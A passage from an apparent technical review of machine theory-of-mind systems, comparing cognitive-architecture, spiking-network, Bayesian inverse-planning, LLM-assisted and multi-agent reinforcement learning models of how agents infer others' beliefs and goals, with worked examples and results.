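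The simulations run on a cognitive architecture, a program that implements a general theory of human thought. Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues describe it in *ACT-R/E* (2013). Each fact in memory has an activation level, which rises when the simulated person has used the fact often or recently, or when something in the situation brings it to mind. If the level is too low, the person can't recall the fact. Each rule for action has a score for how useful it has been. Both the level and the score include random noise, so the same simulated person may remember an order on one occasion and forget it on another, or act differently on the same knowledge.

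In one scenario, a robot and a woman are patrolling an area. Their orders are to go south next, but new orders then send them west. When they finish patrolling the area, she heads south. The robot simulates what she would do under different beliefs and finds that she would go south if she remembered the old order instead of the new one. It reminds her that the orders have changed.

A robot using Devin's rules would have recorded that she knew the new order, because she had received it. Trafton and colleagues criticise other theory-of-mind systems for robots on this point. They say these systems assume either that an observer can tell exactly what a person knows or that surprising behaviour always comes from a different belief about the world. But people also forget things and sometimes do the wrong thing while knowing better.

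To evaluate the robot, Hiatt and colleagues showed 35 people videos of it with a human actor in the patrol scenario and an office scenario, each containing two unexpected actions. The viewers compared it with a robot that pointed out every departure from what it expected and with one that just followed the person, rating each from 1 to 7.

| What the robot did about an unexpected action | Intelligence (mean) | Naturalness (mean) |
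|---|---|---|
| Simulated possible causes and responded to the likeliest | 6.24 | 5.67 |
| Pointed out the discrepancy | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Followed the person | 2.81 | 3.28 |

All the differences were statistically significant, and the viewers ranked the robots in the same order. But the viewers were only watching, and the actor's "forgetting" was staged, so the ratings don't measure how often the robot would find the true cause when a real teammate did something odd.

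Trafton and colleagues report a more demanding test of the same architecture, which compared what the robot inferred about real people's memories with how they behaved. In the experiment, 22 people told a robot a memorised story and were interrupted partway through. For 11 of them, the robot used a model of memory to predict whether they had lost their place, and if so it repeated the last thing they had said. It helped everyone who seemed to need help, with few false alarms. When the researchers later applied the model to the other 11, they found that it would have helped more than 70% of those who needed it and nobody who didn't. The groups were small, and forgetting one's place in a story is simpler than holding a false belief.

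The table's "inference only" label fits the 2011 robot, but Hiatt and Trafton adapted it from a model that also learns, their 2010 account of how children come to pass false-belief tests. At a simulated age of about two, that model can generate several beliefs another child might have about where a marble is, but it always chooses the one that matches its own. It receives a reward when it correctly states where the other child thinks the marble is. Random noise occasionally leads it to pick a different belief, the reward strengthens that choice, and over time it learns to disregard its own knowledge.

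That reward works as a kind of belief label because it depends on what another agent believes. The model learns from training when to choose another agent's belief, but its designers specified what a belief is and which beliefs are possible.

### What a blindfold does

A robot can also learn from experience how it would act and use this to predict what others will do. Trafton and colleagues describe a robot that learned hide-and-seek from comments such as "I can still see you!" When seeking, it searched the places where it would have hidden. Zeng's network, listed in the table, does something similar with sight.

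*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment based on Senju's study of infants and blindfolds. Its humanoid robots run a spiking neural network, whose units send a pulse when their voltage passes a threshold, roughly as nerve cells do. The network's parts are named after brain areas and given those areas' supposed functions. Only two parts learn, and all other connection weights stay fixed.

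The first part learns, over 160 trials, when the robot can see an object. The experimenters put an object in one of two places and then hold up a blindfold, turn the robot around or move the object. The network learns to output whether the robot now perceives the object on the left, the object on the right, or nothing. One group of robots trains with an opaque blindfold and the other with a transparent one that looks the same from outside. Neither group sees another robot wear a blindfold at this stage.

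The second part learns in 50 trials that hidden objects still exist. The robot sees an object, then a box covering it, and then the object again when the box is gone. The network learns to output the object's location while the box covers it.

The designers built everything except the two trained parts. Standard image-recognition software identifies the objects and the other robot, and detects whether either robot is wearing a blindfold or has turned around. A fixed part of the network separates information about the robot itself from information about the other robot, passes both through the trained parts, and stores the results separately as the robot's own belief and the other's. When the two beliefs conflict, fixed inhibitory connections suppress the robot's own belief so that it can answer a question about the other's.

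In the blindfold test, the observer saw a toy ladybird go into a yellow box while a blue robot watched. The experimenters put a blindfold between the blue robot and the ladybird, moved the ladybird to a green box, and took the blindfold away. They asked, "Where is the ladybird according to the blue robot?" Observers that had trained with the opaque blindfold pointed to the yellow box, and those that had trained with the transparent one pointed to the green box. When asked where they themselves thought it was, both groups pointed to the green box. In the second test, the blue robot either turned around or kept watching while the ladybird moved. Zeng and colleagues ran each test 20 times, and the observer robots answered correctly every time.

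A control also tested whether the robots had simply learned to associate a blindfold with ignorance. When the blindfold lay on the desk, where it blocked nobody's view, both groups correctly answered that the blue robot had seen the move. This control required some extra training with blindfolds that weren't in the way.

When Zeng and colleagues cut the first trained part of the network from three hidden units to two or fewer, the robot could still learn what a blindfold did to its own sight, but failed to apply this to the blue robot. It also failed when they removed either set of inhibitory connections, because its own view of the scene or its own belief took over. The robot therefore needed both what it had learned and the fixed connections that let it apply this to another robot.

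The method also carries the usual risk of simulation. An observer that has only worn an opaque blindfold will assume that the blue robot's blindfold is opaque too. If the blue robot's blindfold were transparent, the observer would attribute a false belief to it even though it had seen everything, and the design gives the observer no way to correct the mistake from the blue robot's behaviour.

### Whether Zeng's network learns others' beliefs

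Bianco and colleagues classify the network as one that infers mental states but doesn't learn beliefs or any other mental state. The network represents the blue robot's belief with a pair of units, which stand for the two places where that robot might think the ladybird is. Whether they are right about learning depends on how those units get their values.

The labels for the first trained part recorded what the robot itself perceived, and those for the second recorded where the object was when the box came off. No label recorded what another agent saw or believed. While the second part was being trained, the object always stayed where it was under the box, so no example contained a false belief, even one of the robot's own. The robot learned when things are visible and that hidden things stay where they were, and the designers arranged for it to apply this knowledge to the blue robot.

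Yet when it does apply them, the trained connections compute the blue robot's belief. Both groups of observers had the same fixed connections and saw the same test scene, but they gave opposite answers because they had learned different things. It is therefore hard to say that the designers supplied the model of the other.

The cross for explicit belief learning is right, since nobody trained the network to output another agent's belief. The other cross is doubtful, because what someone can see is arguably a mental state, and the network learned how blindfolds and turning around affect it. Bianco and colleagues can't defend this cross by saying that the network learned this only about itself, because their own proposal trains a separate network on an agent's own beliefs and counts as learning about others' beliefs. The two differ in their training labels, which are beliefs in Bianco and colleagues'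 proposal and perceptions and object locations in Zeng's.

A tick in the middle column would therefore be fairer, with a note that the attribution to others is built in. The learned part is also narrow. The network has inputs for a blindfold and for turning around but none for leaving the room, so it would need a new input and more training before it could infer that the woman in the kitchen had not seen the mug being moved.

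## Bayesian models that work backwards from actions to beliefs and desires

Devin and Alami's robot infers what its partner knows from what she could see, and Demiris and Khadhouri's robot infers what a person is doing from how she moves. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) combines both kinds of evidence in one model. The model assumes that people notice whatever is in their line of sight, update their beliefs to match, and then take an efficient route to what they want. It uses inverse planning to work back from a person's path to their beliefs and desires.

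### A student looking for lunch

A hungry student leaves his office. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

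People who watched an animation of this judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The truck he wanted isn't in the scene, so a program that assumes people want whatever they walk towards could not reach this conclusion.

In the model, the student is a POMDP agent who knows where he is but has to find out which truck is in which spot. His desires are numbers that measure how much he would gain by eating at each truck. Each step slightly reduces his total reward. He usually takes the action with the highest expected value, because the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × its expected value). He would move at random if β were zero, and would almost always take the best action if β were very large.

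The observer starts with a grid of candidate beliefs and desires, all about equally probable. For each combination it computes how a student of that sort would plan, and how probable the observed steps would then be. For a single action, the rule is

*Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)*

where B₀ is the student's belief before he looks, B₁ is his belief afterwards, and B stands for both. D is his desires, P is what he perceives, S is the situation and A is his action. Read from the right, the factors give the plausibility of a combination before he acts, what he would see in that situation, how seeing it would change his belief, and how likely he would then be to do what he did. For a whole path, the model repeats the calculation and carries the belief along from step to step.

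The result is a *joint* posterior, a probability for each combination of beliefs, desires and percepts, because the student's walk is evidence about all of them together. The same rule also works forwards, from what a person has seen to what she believes. In the mug example, the robot has to predict where the woman will look before she has done anything, so it would reason forwards, much as Devin's robot does. If she then went straight to the dishwasher, it would have to reason backwards and reconsider what she believed or wanted.

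### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the Lebanese truck, L, is in the near spot, and the Korean truck, K, may or may not be in the hidden spot behind the building. The student wants either K or L, and he either expects K to be there or thinks it unlikely. The four combinations of desire and belief start out equally probable. He then walks past L to look behind the building.

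| What he wants and expects | Before | Probability that he walks past L | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants K, expects it there | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.64 |
| Wants K, doesn't expect it | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Wants L, expects K there | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.04 |
| Wants L, doesn't expect K | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.35, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The first two rows together give a probability of about 0.93 that he wants K, up from 0.5. The probability that he expects K behind the building has risen only to about 0.68, because someone who badly wants Korean food might check even if he doubts it is there. The walk is evidence about his belief only if he wants K. If the observer learned that he wanted L, the detour would be a mistake, and both beliefs would be equally probable again.

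The figures in the third column come from a planner. When β is 2.5, a student choosing between two actions takes the one with the higher expected value 90% of the time if the difference is about 0.9 units.

Suppose the student now rounds the corner and an empty parking spot comes into view. The model sets his belief that K is there to zero, because its designers wrote a rule that people notice everything in view. If he was looking at his phone, the rule gives the wrong answer, and the program cannot correct it by observing more students. The model belongs in the "inference only" class because it represents beliefs explicitly, as probabilities that a programmer can read and check, but has not learned how beliefs form. In the full model, Baker and colleagues fitted only β to data, and the data were human observers' judgements.

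### How closely the model matches people

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animated scenes of this kind. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start about the far spot. Baker and colleagues varied the trucks, the walls, the starting point and the path, which gave 78 scenes. They analysed only 73, because the student behaved irrationally in the other five.

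They compared the full model with three simpler ones. In *TrueBelief*, the student knows where every truck is. In *NoCost*, walking takes him no effort. *MotionHeuristic* has no model of a mind and predicts people's ratings from cues such as movement towards a truck, using ten weights fitted to those ratings.

The second experiment tested inferences about the world instead. 176 people watched an actor look for the best available of three food carts, and had to work out from his path where the carts were. They couldn't see the carts, but they knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. In one scene, he can see the north spot from the start, goes to look at the west spot, and comes back to eat at the north one without checking the east. Nearly everyone concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east, since he must have left B to look for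 A, found A closed and returned.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. Each figure is the median over 100,000 random splits of the scenes, with the model fitted on one part and tested on the other.

| Model | Desires, first experiment | Beliefs, first experiment | Cart locations, second experiment |
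|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief was bound to fail at inferring beliefs, but it also did worse at inferring desires. A program that only has to guess what people want can therefore do better if it also represents what they believe.

The case against simple cues is less clear. In the first experiment, MotionHeuristic predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, although its predictions fell into two clumps with little variation within each. The second experiment is better evidence against them, because the heuristic did much worse there even with 48 fitted weights. The full model's fit is also coarse, despite the 0.91. The scenes fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and within a type the model's predictions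 about desires were almost unrelated to people's ratings.

All these figures measure agreement with human observers, which is the right test for a theory of human psychology. They don't show that the inferences are correct, because the student is an animated triangle with no actual beliefs to compare them with. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may overestimate how rational others are, in which case a robot that reproduced human judgements perfectly would make the same mistake.

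### The price of inverse planning

The food-truck scene illustrates Bianco and colleagues' objection that the observer needs the actor's own POMDP. The observer has to know the layout of the campus, the possible arrangements of trucks, what is visible from each square, the penalty for each step and how the student updates his beliefs. It infers only his initial beliefs and his tastes.

The second drawback is the amount of computation required. Finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, and an observer who inverts the planner has to do this for many candidate minds. For the cart experiment, the program computed a plan for each of 24 possible worlds and each initial belief. In a real kitchen, ten objects that could each be in any of four places have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible arrangements, and a single belief about them assigns a probability to each one. Baker and colleagues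 used approximate planners and point out that modern ones can handle millions of states. They also suggest that neural networks could learn to approximate the inference quickly.

Six years earlier, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner had kept the computation manageable by inferring only the actor's goal. Their observer is given everything else about the actor's POMDP, including his initial belief, and doesn't need a complete record of his actions.

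In their example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2. B is most likely in drawer 2 and has a 0.1 chance of being in drawer 1. He overlooks an item in an open drawer one time in five. He opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The most natural explanation is that he wants A, didn't find it the first time, and is checking again. The program raises the probability of "A only" from 0.4 to 0.53 and lowers "B only" from 0.4 to 0.31.

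To get these figures, a planner first computes the expected cost of reaching each goal from any belief the man might have. The program then simulates many searches for each goal and counts how many contain the observed actions in the right order, even if unobserved actions come between them.

In a simulated kitchen with 69,120 states and five possible dishes, the program identified the right dish in 73% of cases when given 30% of the cook's actions, and in 95% when given 70%. It took about a minute and a half per case. The simulated cook followed plans from the same POMDP that the program used to interpret his actions, so the program's model of him was exactly right, which it wouldn't be with a person.

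The simulated searches contain beliefs, which change as the man opens drawers. But every search starts from the belief given to the observer, so the program can't discover that he started with a different one. Ramírez and Geffner propose adding a set of possible initial beliefs, which would bring their method close to Baker's. They leave cases where the actor and observer have different models as a challenge for later work.

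### Models of children

Two of the Bayesian systems in Bianco and colleagues' table are theories of how children think. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues (2013) showed 10-month-old infants a puppet that repeatedly chose one toy over another. Two other puppets then each gave it access to one of the toys. The infants tended to prefer the puppet that gave access to the favourite toy, but only if that puppet had seen the earlier choices. In the accompanying model, a helper wants another agent to get what that agent wants, but can act on this wish only if it knows what the agent wants.

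Asakura and Inui (2016) modelled older children's answers in false-belief tests, and combined the two theories that Winfield chose between. Their Bayesian network contains a model of the self, for simulation, and a model of others, for reasoning by rules. It predicts that a child's chance of passing a false-belief test is roughly the product of the chances of passing two easier tests. The first tests whether the child understands that people can hold different opinions about where something is, and the second that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is inside. If 80% of a group pass one and 70% pass the other, about 56% should pass the false-belief test. The prediction fitted published results from preschool children well.

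In both cases, researchers wrote the model of the other mind and compared its output with what children do. Neither program learned its model from experience, so the table correctly classes both as inference only, even though Asakura and Inui study how an ability develops.

### Acting on the inference

Baker's observer only watches, whereas the agent that Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues built in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) uses its estimate of another agent's beliefs to plan its own moves. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions using a single score, the expected free energy, that rewards both reaching preferred outcomes and gaining information.

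The agent keeps four sets of beliefs: about its own state, about the world, about the other agent's state, and about what the other agent believes about the world. To plan a step, it first uses the last two sets to predict what the other agent will do and how that action would change the world and the other agent's beliefs. It then evaluates its own options. It repeats this for later steps and chooses the action with the best overall score.

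Pitliya and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid. In the first task, two agents in opposite corners had to swap places, and the shortest route for both went through the centre. Two ordinary agents collided there and stayed stuck, but when one agent had the new planner, it predicted the other's route and went around. In the second task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner. Two ordinary agents both went for it and one got nothing, while an agent with the new planner left that apple to the other and found one elsewhere.

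The design can represent a false belief because it stores the other agent's view of the world separately, but neither task requires this. In the first task, the agents can see each other and nothing relevant is hidden, and in the second they start with the same knowledge about the apples. A planner that predicted the other agent's shortest route to a known goal would have managed both. Pitliya and colleagues also gave the agent the other agent's goals and a fixed model of its behavior. They report individual runs without aggregate statistics. Only one agent in each pair had the new planner, so the tests don't cover two agents predicting each other, as Winfield's robots did.

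The agent doesn't need to be told what the other agent believes, but its designers told it nearly everything else. The main claim, that it infers another's beliefs from behaviour alone, is therefore true only in a limited sense. Pitliya and colleagues propose that future versions learn the other agent's model and preferences as they go.

### A language model as the model-builder

The designers of all these systems had to decide in advance which variables matter, such as beliefs about parking spots in the food-truck scene. A different story would need different variables. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model, a program trained to predict text, to choose them. AutoToM takes a written description and a question about someone's mental state, and builds a Bayesian model for that question.

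The language model first extracts observable information, such as events and actions. It then proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that might be enough to answer the question and suggests a few possible values for each. It also estimates the probabilities that connect the variables, such as how likely a person with a certain belief and goal would be to take the observed action. AutoToM then combines the estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, it adds another variable or goes back to an earlier moment in the story.

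AutoToM stops expanding its model when a score passes a threshold of −0.693. The score is the negative of the answer's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, minus a small penalty for each hidden variable. In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's first model considers only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The entropy is then 0.693 and the penalty 0.04, so the score is −0.733, below the threshold. AutoToM adds her goal and her action, because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged. If the new model gave "fresh" a probability of 0.95, the entropy would fall to about 0.2 and the score would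 easily pass the threshold.

Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly. GPT-4o, the language model inside it, got 63.4% when asked directly. A version with Bayesian models specified by people got 82.7%, so automating that step reduced accuracy only slightly. AutoToM's advantage over asking GPT-4o directly was largest on long descriptions of someone searching a home (75.5% against 44%) and small on short everyday stories (86.9% against 82.4%). Much stronger language models have since replaced GPT-4o, and they may gain less from the added Bayesian modeling. Zhang and colleagues also include food-truck scenes among their tests.

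AutoToM is harder to classify than Baker's model. Its designers wrote the list of variable types (goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other agents) and the rule for combining probabilities, but it relies on a language model that learned from text how seeing something changes a belief. If Kavya had been looking at her phone, AutoToM could take this into account without a written rule about phones. Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a variable that matters. The part that deals with how beliefs form is better described as learned by a program, although nobody trained it with belief labels for this purpose.

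### Where the candidate beliefs come from

In *The Theory of Mind Utility* (June 2026), Gurney and Marsella criticised Bayesian accounts for generally taking belief states as inputs. They argued that the hard part of theory of mind is reconstructing what someone has been told or shown, in what order, by whom, and how far she trusted each source. In their example, Sam reads "chocolate" on a bag that contains popcorn. She will believe the label if it is all she has to go on, but if a trusted friend has told her to ignore it because the bag contains popcorn, she will believe the friend. An observer who considers only what Sam can see will get the second case wrong.

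The criticism is too broad if it includes the 2017 model. Gurney and Marsella direct it at Baker's work of 2009 and 2011, and they accept that such models are well suited to attributing beliefs and desires together. In the food-truck scene, the student's later beliefs follow from what he sees, but his initial beliefs come from a grid that the designers laid out, and the model doesn't explain how he might have acquired them. It also doesn't allow anyone to tell him where the Mexican truck is. Devin's robot records what its partner has heard, but not whether she believed it.

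Gurney and Marsella's alternative builds small diagrams of who has learned what from whom. It scores how well each candidate diagram fits the person's history and behaviour, and accepts the best one once confidence is high enough. Confidence is 1 minus the product of (1 − fit) over all the candidates tried, so two incompatible explanations with a fit of 0.6 each give a confidence of 0.84. Under Bayes' rule the two would compete, and neither could have a probability much above a half. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that their figure measures whether the behaviour makes sense, not whether the chosen explanation is right. They have shown with a simulation that the definitions are consistent, but have not yet tested them on people. In their theory, trust should affect belief, but whoever implements it has to supply the exact formulas.

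A Bayesian model can also learn whom to trust. Patacchiola and Cangelosi (2016) modelled an experiment in which adults tell a child where a sticker is, some helpfully and others misleadingly. They designed a Bayesian network with variables for the beliefs and actions of the child and the informant, and the program learned the probabilities from its dealings with each informant. Suppose, for example, that the program starts out undecided, as if it had already received one good tip and one bad one. If an informant then misleads it five times out of six, the total is two good tips out of eight, so the program gives the next tip a 0.25 probability of being true. When this informant points to the left-hand box, the program should look in the right-hand one. In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) combined a model of this kind with a memory of past episodes in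 a humanoid robot, and obtained the same results as the experiment with children.

Bianco and colleagues class the 2016 model as inference only, but it also learns in the ordinary sense of the word, because its model of an informant changes with experience. The program keeps what it found out about an informant's reliability and uses it to interpret whatever that person says later, whereas Baker's observer starts each scene afresh. One can defend the classification because the program merely estimates this hidden quantity in a network that others designed, just as Baker's observer estimates how much a student likes Korean food.

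The program learns whether someone tends to help or mislead, which is close enough to an intention to justify a tick in the table's middle column. The cross for beliefs should stay, because the program's training feedback shows only where the sticker was, not what the informant believed, and the program never learns how informants form beliefs. If an adult gave wrong directions because someone had moved the sticker behind her back, the program would rate her as less reliable, just as it would a liar.

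## Reinforcement learning agents that learn others' goals

Patacchiola and Cangelosi's program learned how far to trust each informant, but people had designed the network that stored what it learned. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn more for itself. It tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same world, and each one's reward depends partly on what the others do.

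Many of these agents learn *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. After each move, the agent corrects its estimate:

*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]*

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the situation that follows. The maximum is over the next actions a′, α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates these values.

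If the other agent never changes its policy, the learner can treat it as part of the world, like a door that sticks one time in ten. Suppose running straight at the goal is worth 1 if the opponent stays put and −1 if it blocks. Against an opponent that blocks one time in ten, the run is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If the opponent starts to block nine times in ten, the run is worth −0.8, although the pitch looks the same. An agent that sees only the pitch learns an average of these two values, which is wrong in both cases.

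### A second network for the opponent

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a second network to a deep Q-network. It takes statistics about the opponent's past behaviour and turns them into an encoding, a short list of numbers. He and colleagues called the result DRON and tried two ways of using the encoding:

- *Concatenation* joins the encoding to the network's description of the game, and the last layers estimate Q-values from both.
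- A *mixture of experts* has several sub-networks, each with its own estimate Qᵢ of the Q-values. The encoding determines a weight wᵢ for each expert, and the final estimate is the weighted sum Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a). One expert can then specialise in cautious opponents and another in aggressive ones.

In the basic version, reward is the only training signal, so training shapes the encoding to hold whatever helps the agent score. In another version, the opponent network also learns to predict the opponent's action or style of play, with the actual action or style as the label.

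The first test was a two-player soccer game on a six-by-nine grid. The opponent followed written rules and chose at random before each game whether to attack or only defend. The statistics included how often the opponent had approached or avoided the agent and how often the agent had lost the ball to it. For comparison, He and colleagues also trained ordinary deep Q-networks against one style of play or both.

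| Agent | Average reward against an attacker | Average reward against a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained against attackers only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Ordinary, trained against defenders only | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary, trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, concatenation | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, mixture of experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

DRON did better than the ordinary agent trained against both styles, and all of the gain came against attackers. But the ordinary agent trained only against attackers would average about 0.69 over an even mix of opponents, slightly more than either version of DRON, so a good player of this game hardly needs to know which style it faces.

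The quiz game, quiz bowl, is better evidence. A moderator reads out a question that starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and the first player to buzz in with the right answer scores. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5. A separate network guessed the answer, while the agent learned when to buzz against recorded human players. The agent's input included how many questions each player had answered, how early they usually buzzed and how often they were wrong.

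DRON averaged 1.29 points per question with the mixture of experts and 1.04 with concatenation. An ordinary deep Q-network averaged 0.95, and an agent that ignored its opponents averaged 0.80. The difference was largest against the slowest players, who buzzed in the last quarter of the question. Both versions of DRON gained points against them (0.56 and 0.81 per question), while the ordinary network lost 1.01 points per question by buzzing too early.

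Labels for the opponent's behaviour helped only one of the two designs. In the quiz, they raised the concatenation version from 1.04 to 1.34 when it predicted how the opponent would buzz, and to 1.25 when it predicted the opponent's player type. The mixture of experts fell from 1.29 to 1.00 with the buzzing labels and stayed at 1.29 with the player-type labels. He and colleagues suggest that the experts had already divided up the opponents in a way that the labels may not have matched.

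### Guessing a goal with one's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that explicitly estimates the other player's goal, whereas DRON's encoding has no entry that means "wants the ball" or "wants to buzz early". The agent works out what its own goal would be if it had acted as the other player did. This is a learned version of the simulation that Winfield and Demiris built into robots.

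The agent's policy is a neural network that takes three inputs: the scene from the agent's position (s), the agent's own goal (z) and its guess at the other's goal (ẑ). To choose an action, the agent uses

*π(a | s, z, ẑ; θ)*

where θ stands for the network's weights. To interpret the other player's action a′, it uses the same network with the same weights, but looks at the scene from the other's position (s′) and swaps the two goals:

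*π(a′ | s′, ẑ, z; θ)*

This is the probability that the agent itself would have done a′ in the other's place with the goal ẑ. The agent then changes the guess in the direction that makes the observed action more probable:

*ẑ ← ẑ + η ∇ log π(a′ | s′, ẑ, z; θ)*

The gradient ∇ measures how the log-probability changes with the guess, and η is the step size. The weights θ stay fixed during the game and change afterwards in response to the rewards.

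Suppose the other player wants either red or blue coins and has just moved left. In the other player's position, the agent would move left with probability 0.8 if it wanted red and 0.2 if it wanted blue. The agent's guess about the other player's goal starts with a weight w of 0.5 on red and 0.5 on blue. For simplicity, suppose that the network averages its answers for the two goals by weight, so that the probability of moving left is 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w), or 0.5 at the start. The slope of the logarithm of this probability with respect to w is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.62 and the probability of the observed move rises to about 0.57. The agent passes only the more likely goal to its policy, so it now takes the other player's goal to be red.

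Further updates would push w towards 1, where the observed move is most probable, whereas Bayes' rule would stop at 0.8 after a single move to the left. The weight therefore shows only which goal fits best so far, and later moves can reverse it. Unlike a probability in Baker's model, it doesn't measure how sure the agent should be.

### Coins, recipes and doors

Raileanu and colleagues tested the agent in three gridworld games in which both players saw the whole grid but not each other's goal. They compared it with three baselines. The first had no model of the other player. The second learned to predict the other player's next action. The third made the same prediction with a separate network, adapted from He and colleagues' design but without the hand-made statistics. A fourth agent, which knew the other player's true goal, provided an upper limit on performance.

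| Game | What the players have to do | Result for the goal-guessing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Collect coins of either player's colour and avoid a third colour | Higher reward than all three baselines |
| Recipe | Compete for ingredients when there are only enough for one player's recipe | Won about 75–80% of games, against 15–20% for the baselines |
| Door | One player stands on a switch to open the door to the other's goal | Ahead of the baselines on average, by a smaller margin |

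In the coin game, the players' shared reward is the sum of the squares of the numbers of coins collected in each player's colour, minus the square of the number collected in the third colour. Four coins in each player's colour earn 32 points, but four in one player's colour and four in the third earn nothing. The two baselines that predicted the partner's actions were right about half the time, but picked up as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's. They could often predict the partner's next step without having inferred which colour it was collecting. The agent that guessed its partner's goal picked up clearly more of the partner's colour than of the third, though still fewer than of its own.

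Across the three games, the agent identified the other player's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted a guess as correct only if it stayed correct until the end of the episode. In the coin and recipe games, four out of five correct guesses came within the first five steps. The agent took longer in the door game, and a player who learns late which door to open has already wasted moves. This partly explains the smaller gain in that game.

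The method depends on the other player being much like the agent. In the door game, it worked only because each agent had learned both to stand on switches and to walk to goals. Raileanu and colleagues left for later work the cases where the partner is new or has different abilities or strategies.

### What each agent learns and what it infers

| | Designers supplied | Learned in training | Inferred during play |
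|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Statistics about the opponent and, in some versions, labels for its action or style | The policy and a way to encode opponents | An encoding of the present opponent |
| Raileanu and colleagues | The list of possible goals and the assumption that the other decides as the agent does | The policy, which is also the model of the other | The other's goal |

Bianco and colleagues credit both systems with learning mental states other than beliefs. For He and colleagues' system, that description fits best when the network learns to predict the opponent's style, which is close to an intention. The version trained on reward alone may encode only that the opponent buzzes late.

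Raileanu and colleagues' agent never trains on examples of the other player's goals. It learns to pursue its own goals, and its designers made it apply that knowledge to the other player. Zeng's blindfolded robots applied what they had learned about sight in much the same way. Bianco and colleagues gave the agent a tick and Zeng's network a cross, but if the agent deserves its tick, so does the network.

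### Games in which everyone sees everything

Bianco and colleagues note that both projects focused on fully observable settings, where all the players have the same, correct belief about the board. A belief head trained on such games could get every label right by copying the actual state of the board, without learning what a player believes after failing to see a move.

The quiz is a partial exception. Both players hear the same words, but the agent can't see whether its opponent has thought of an answer or whether that answer is right. The opponent's answer is a belief, and it largely determines when she buzzes. DRON models the opponent only from her habits, so it can learn that she tends to buzz early but not that she knows this particular answer.

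Beliefs can also differ in Raileanu's games, because each player has to guess the other's goal and may guess wrong. The swapped formula leaves this out by putting the agent's true goal z where the other player's guess should go, so the agent treats the other player as already knowing the agent's goal. If the other player wrongly thinks that the agent needs moons and grabs one to block it, the agent will look for a recipe that explains the grab and may conclude that the other player needs moons.

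### Predicting goals with a limited view

Limiting what the players can see doesn't by itself make an agent learn about others' beliefs. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) had two agents compete for food on a grid where each could see only nearby squares. The learner keeps its own estimate of where the food and the opponent are, but it predicts the opponent's destination, not the opponent's beliefs. The prediction is a map with a probability for each square.

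After a game, a program creates the training labels by working backwards through the record. It labels each step with the next place where the opponent got food, or with the opponent's final position if it got none. This method hides the opponent's mistakes. For example, if the opponent heads for food that someone has already eaten, finds nothing and then eats elsewhere, the program labels the whole walk with the place where it finally ate.

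The predictions still helped the learner. When training succeeded, it obtained 95–99.9% of the score expected in an evenly matched game. Without predictions, the same learner got 77–88% on the map with scattered food, and some of its training runs failed badly. Predictions also helped against an unfamiliar opponent that looked for food too. They did not help against an opponent that could see everything and only chased the learner, because that opponent had no destination of its own to predict.

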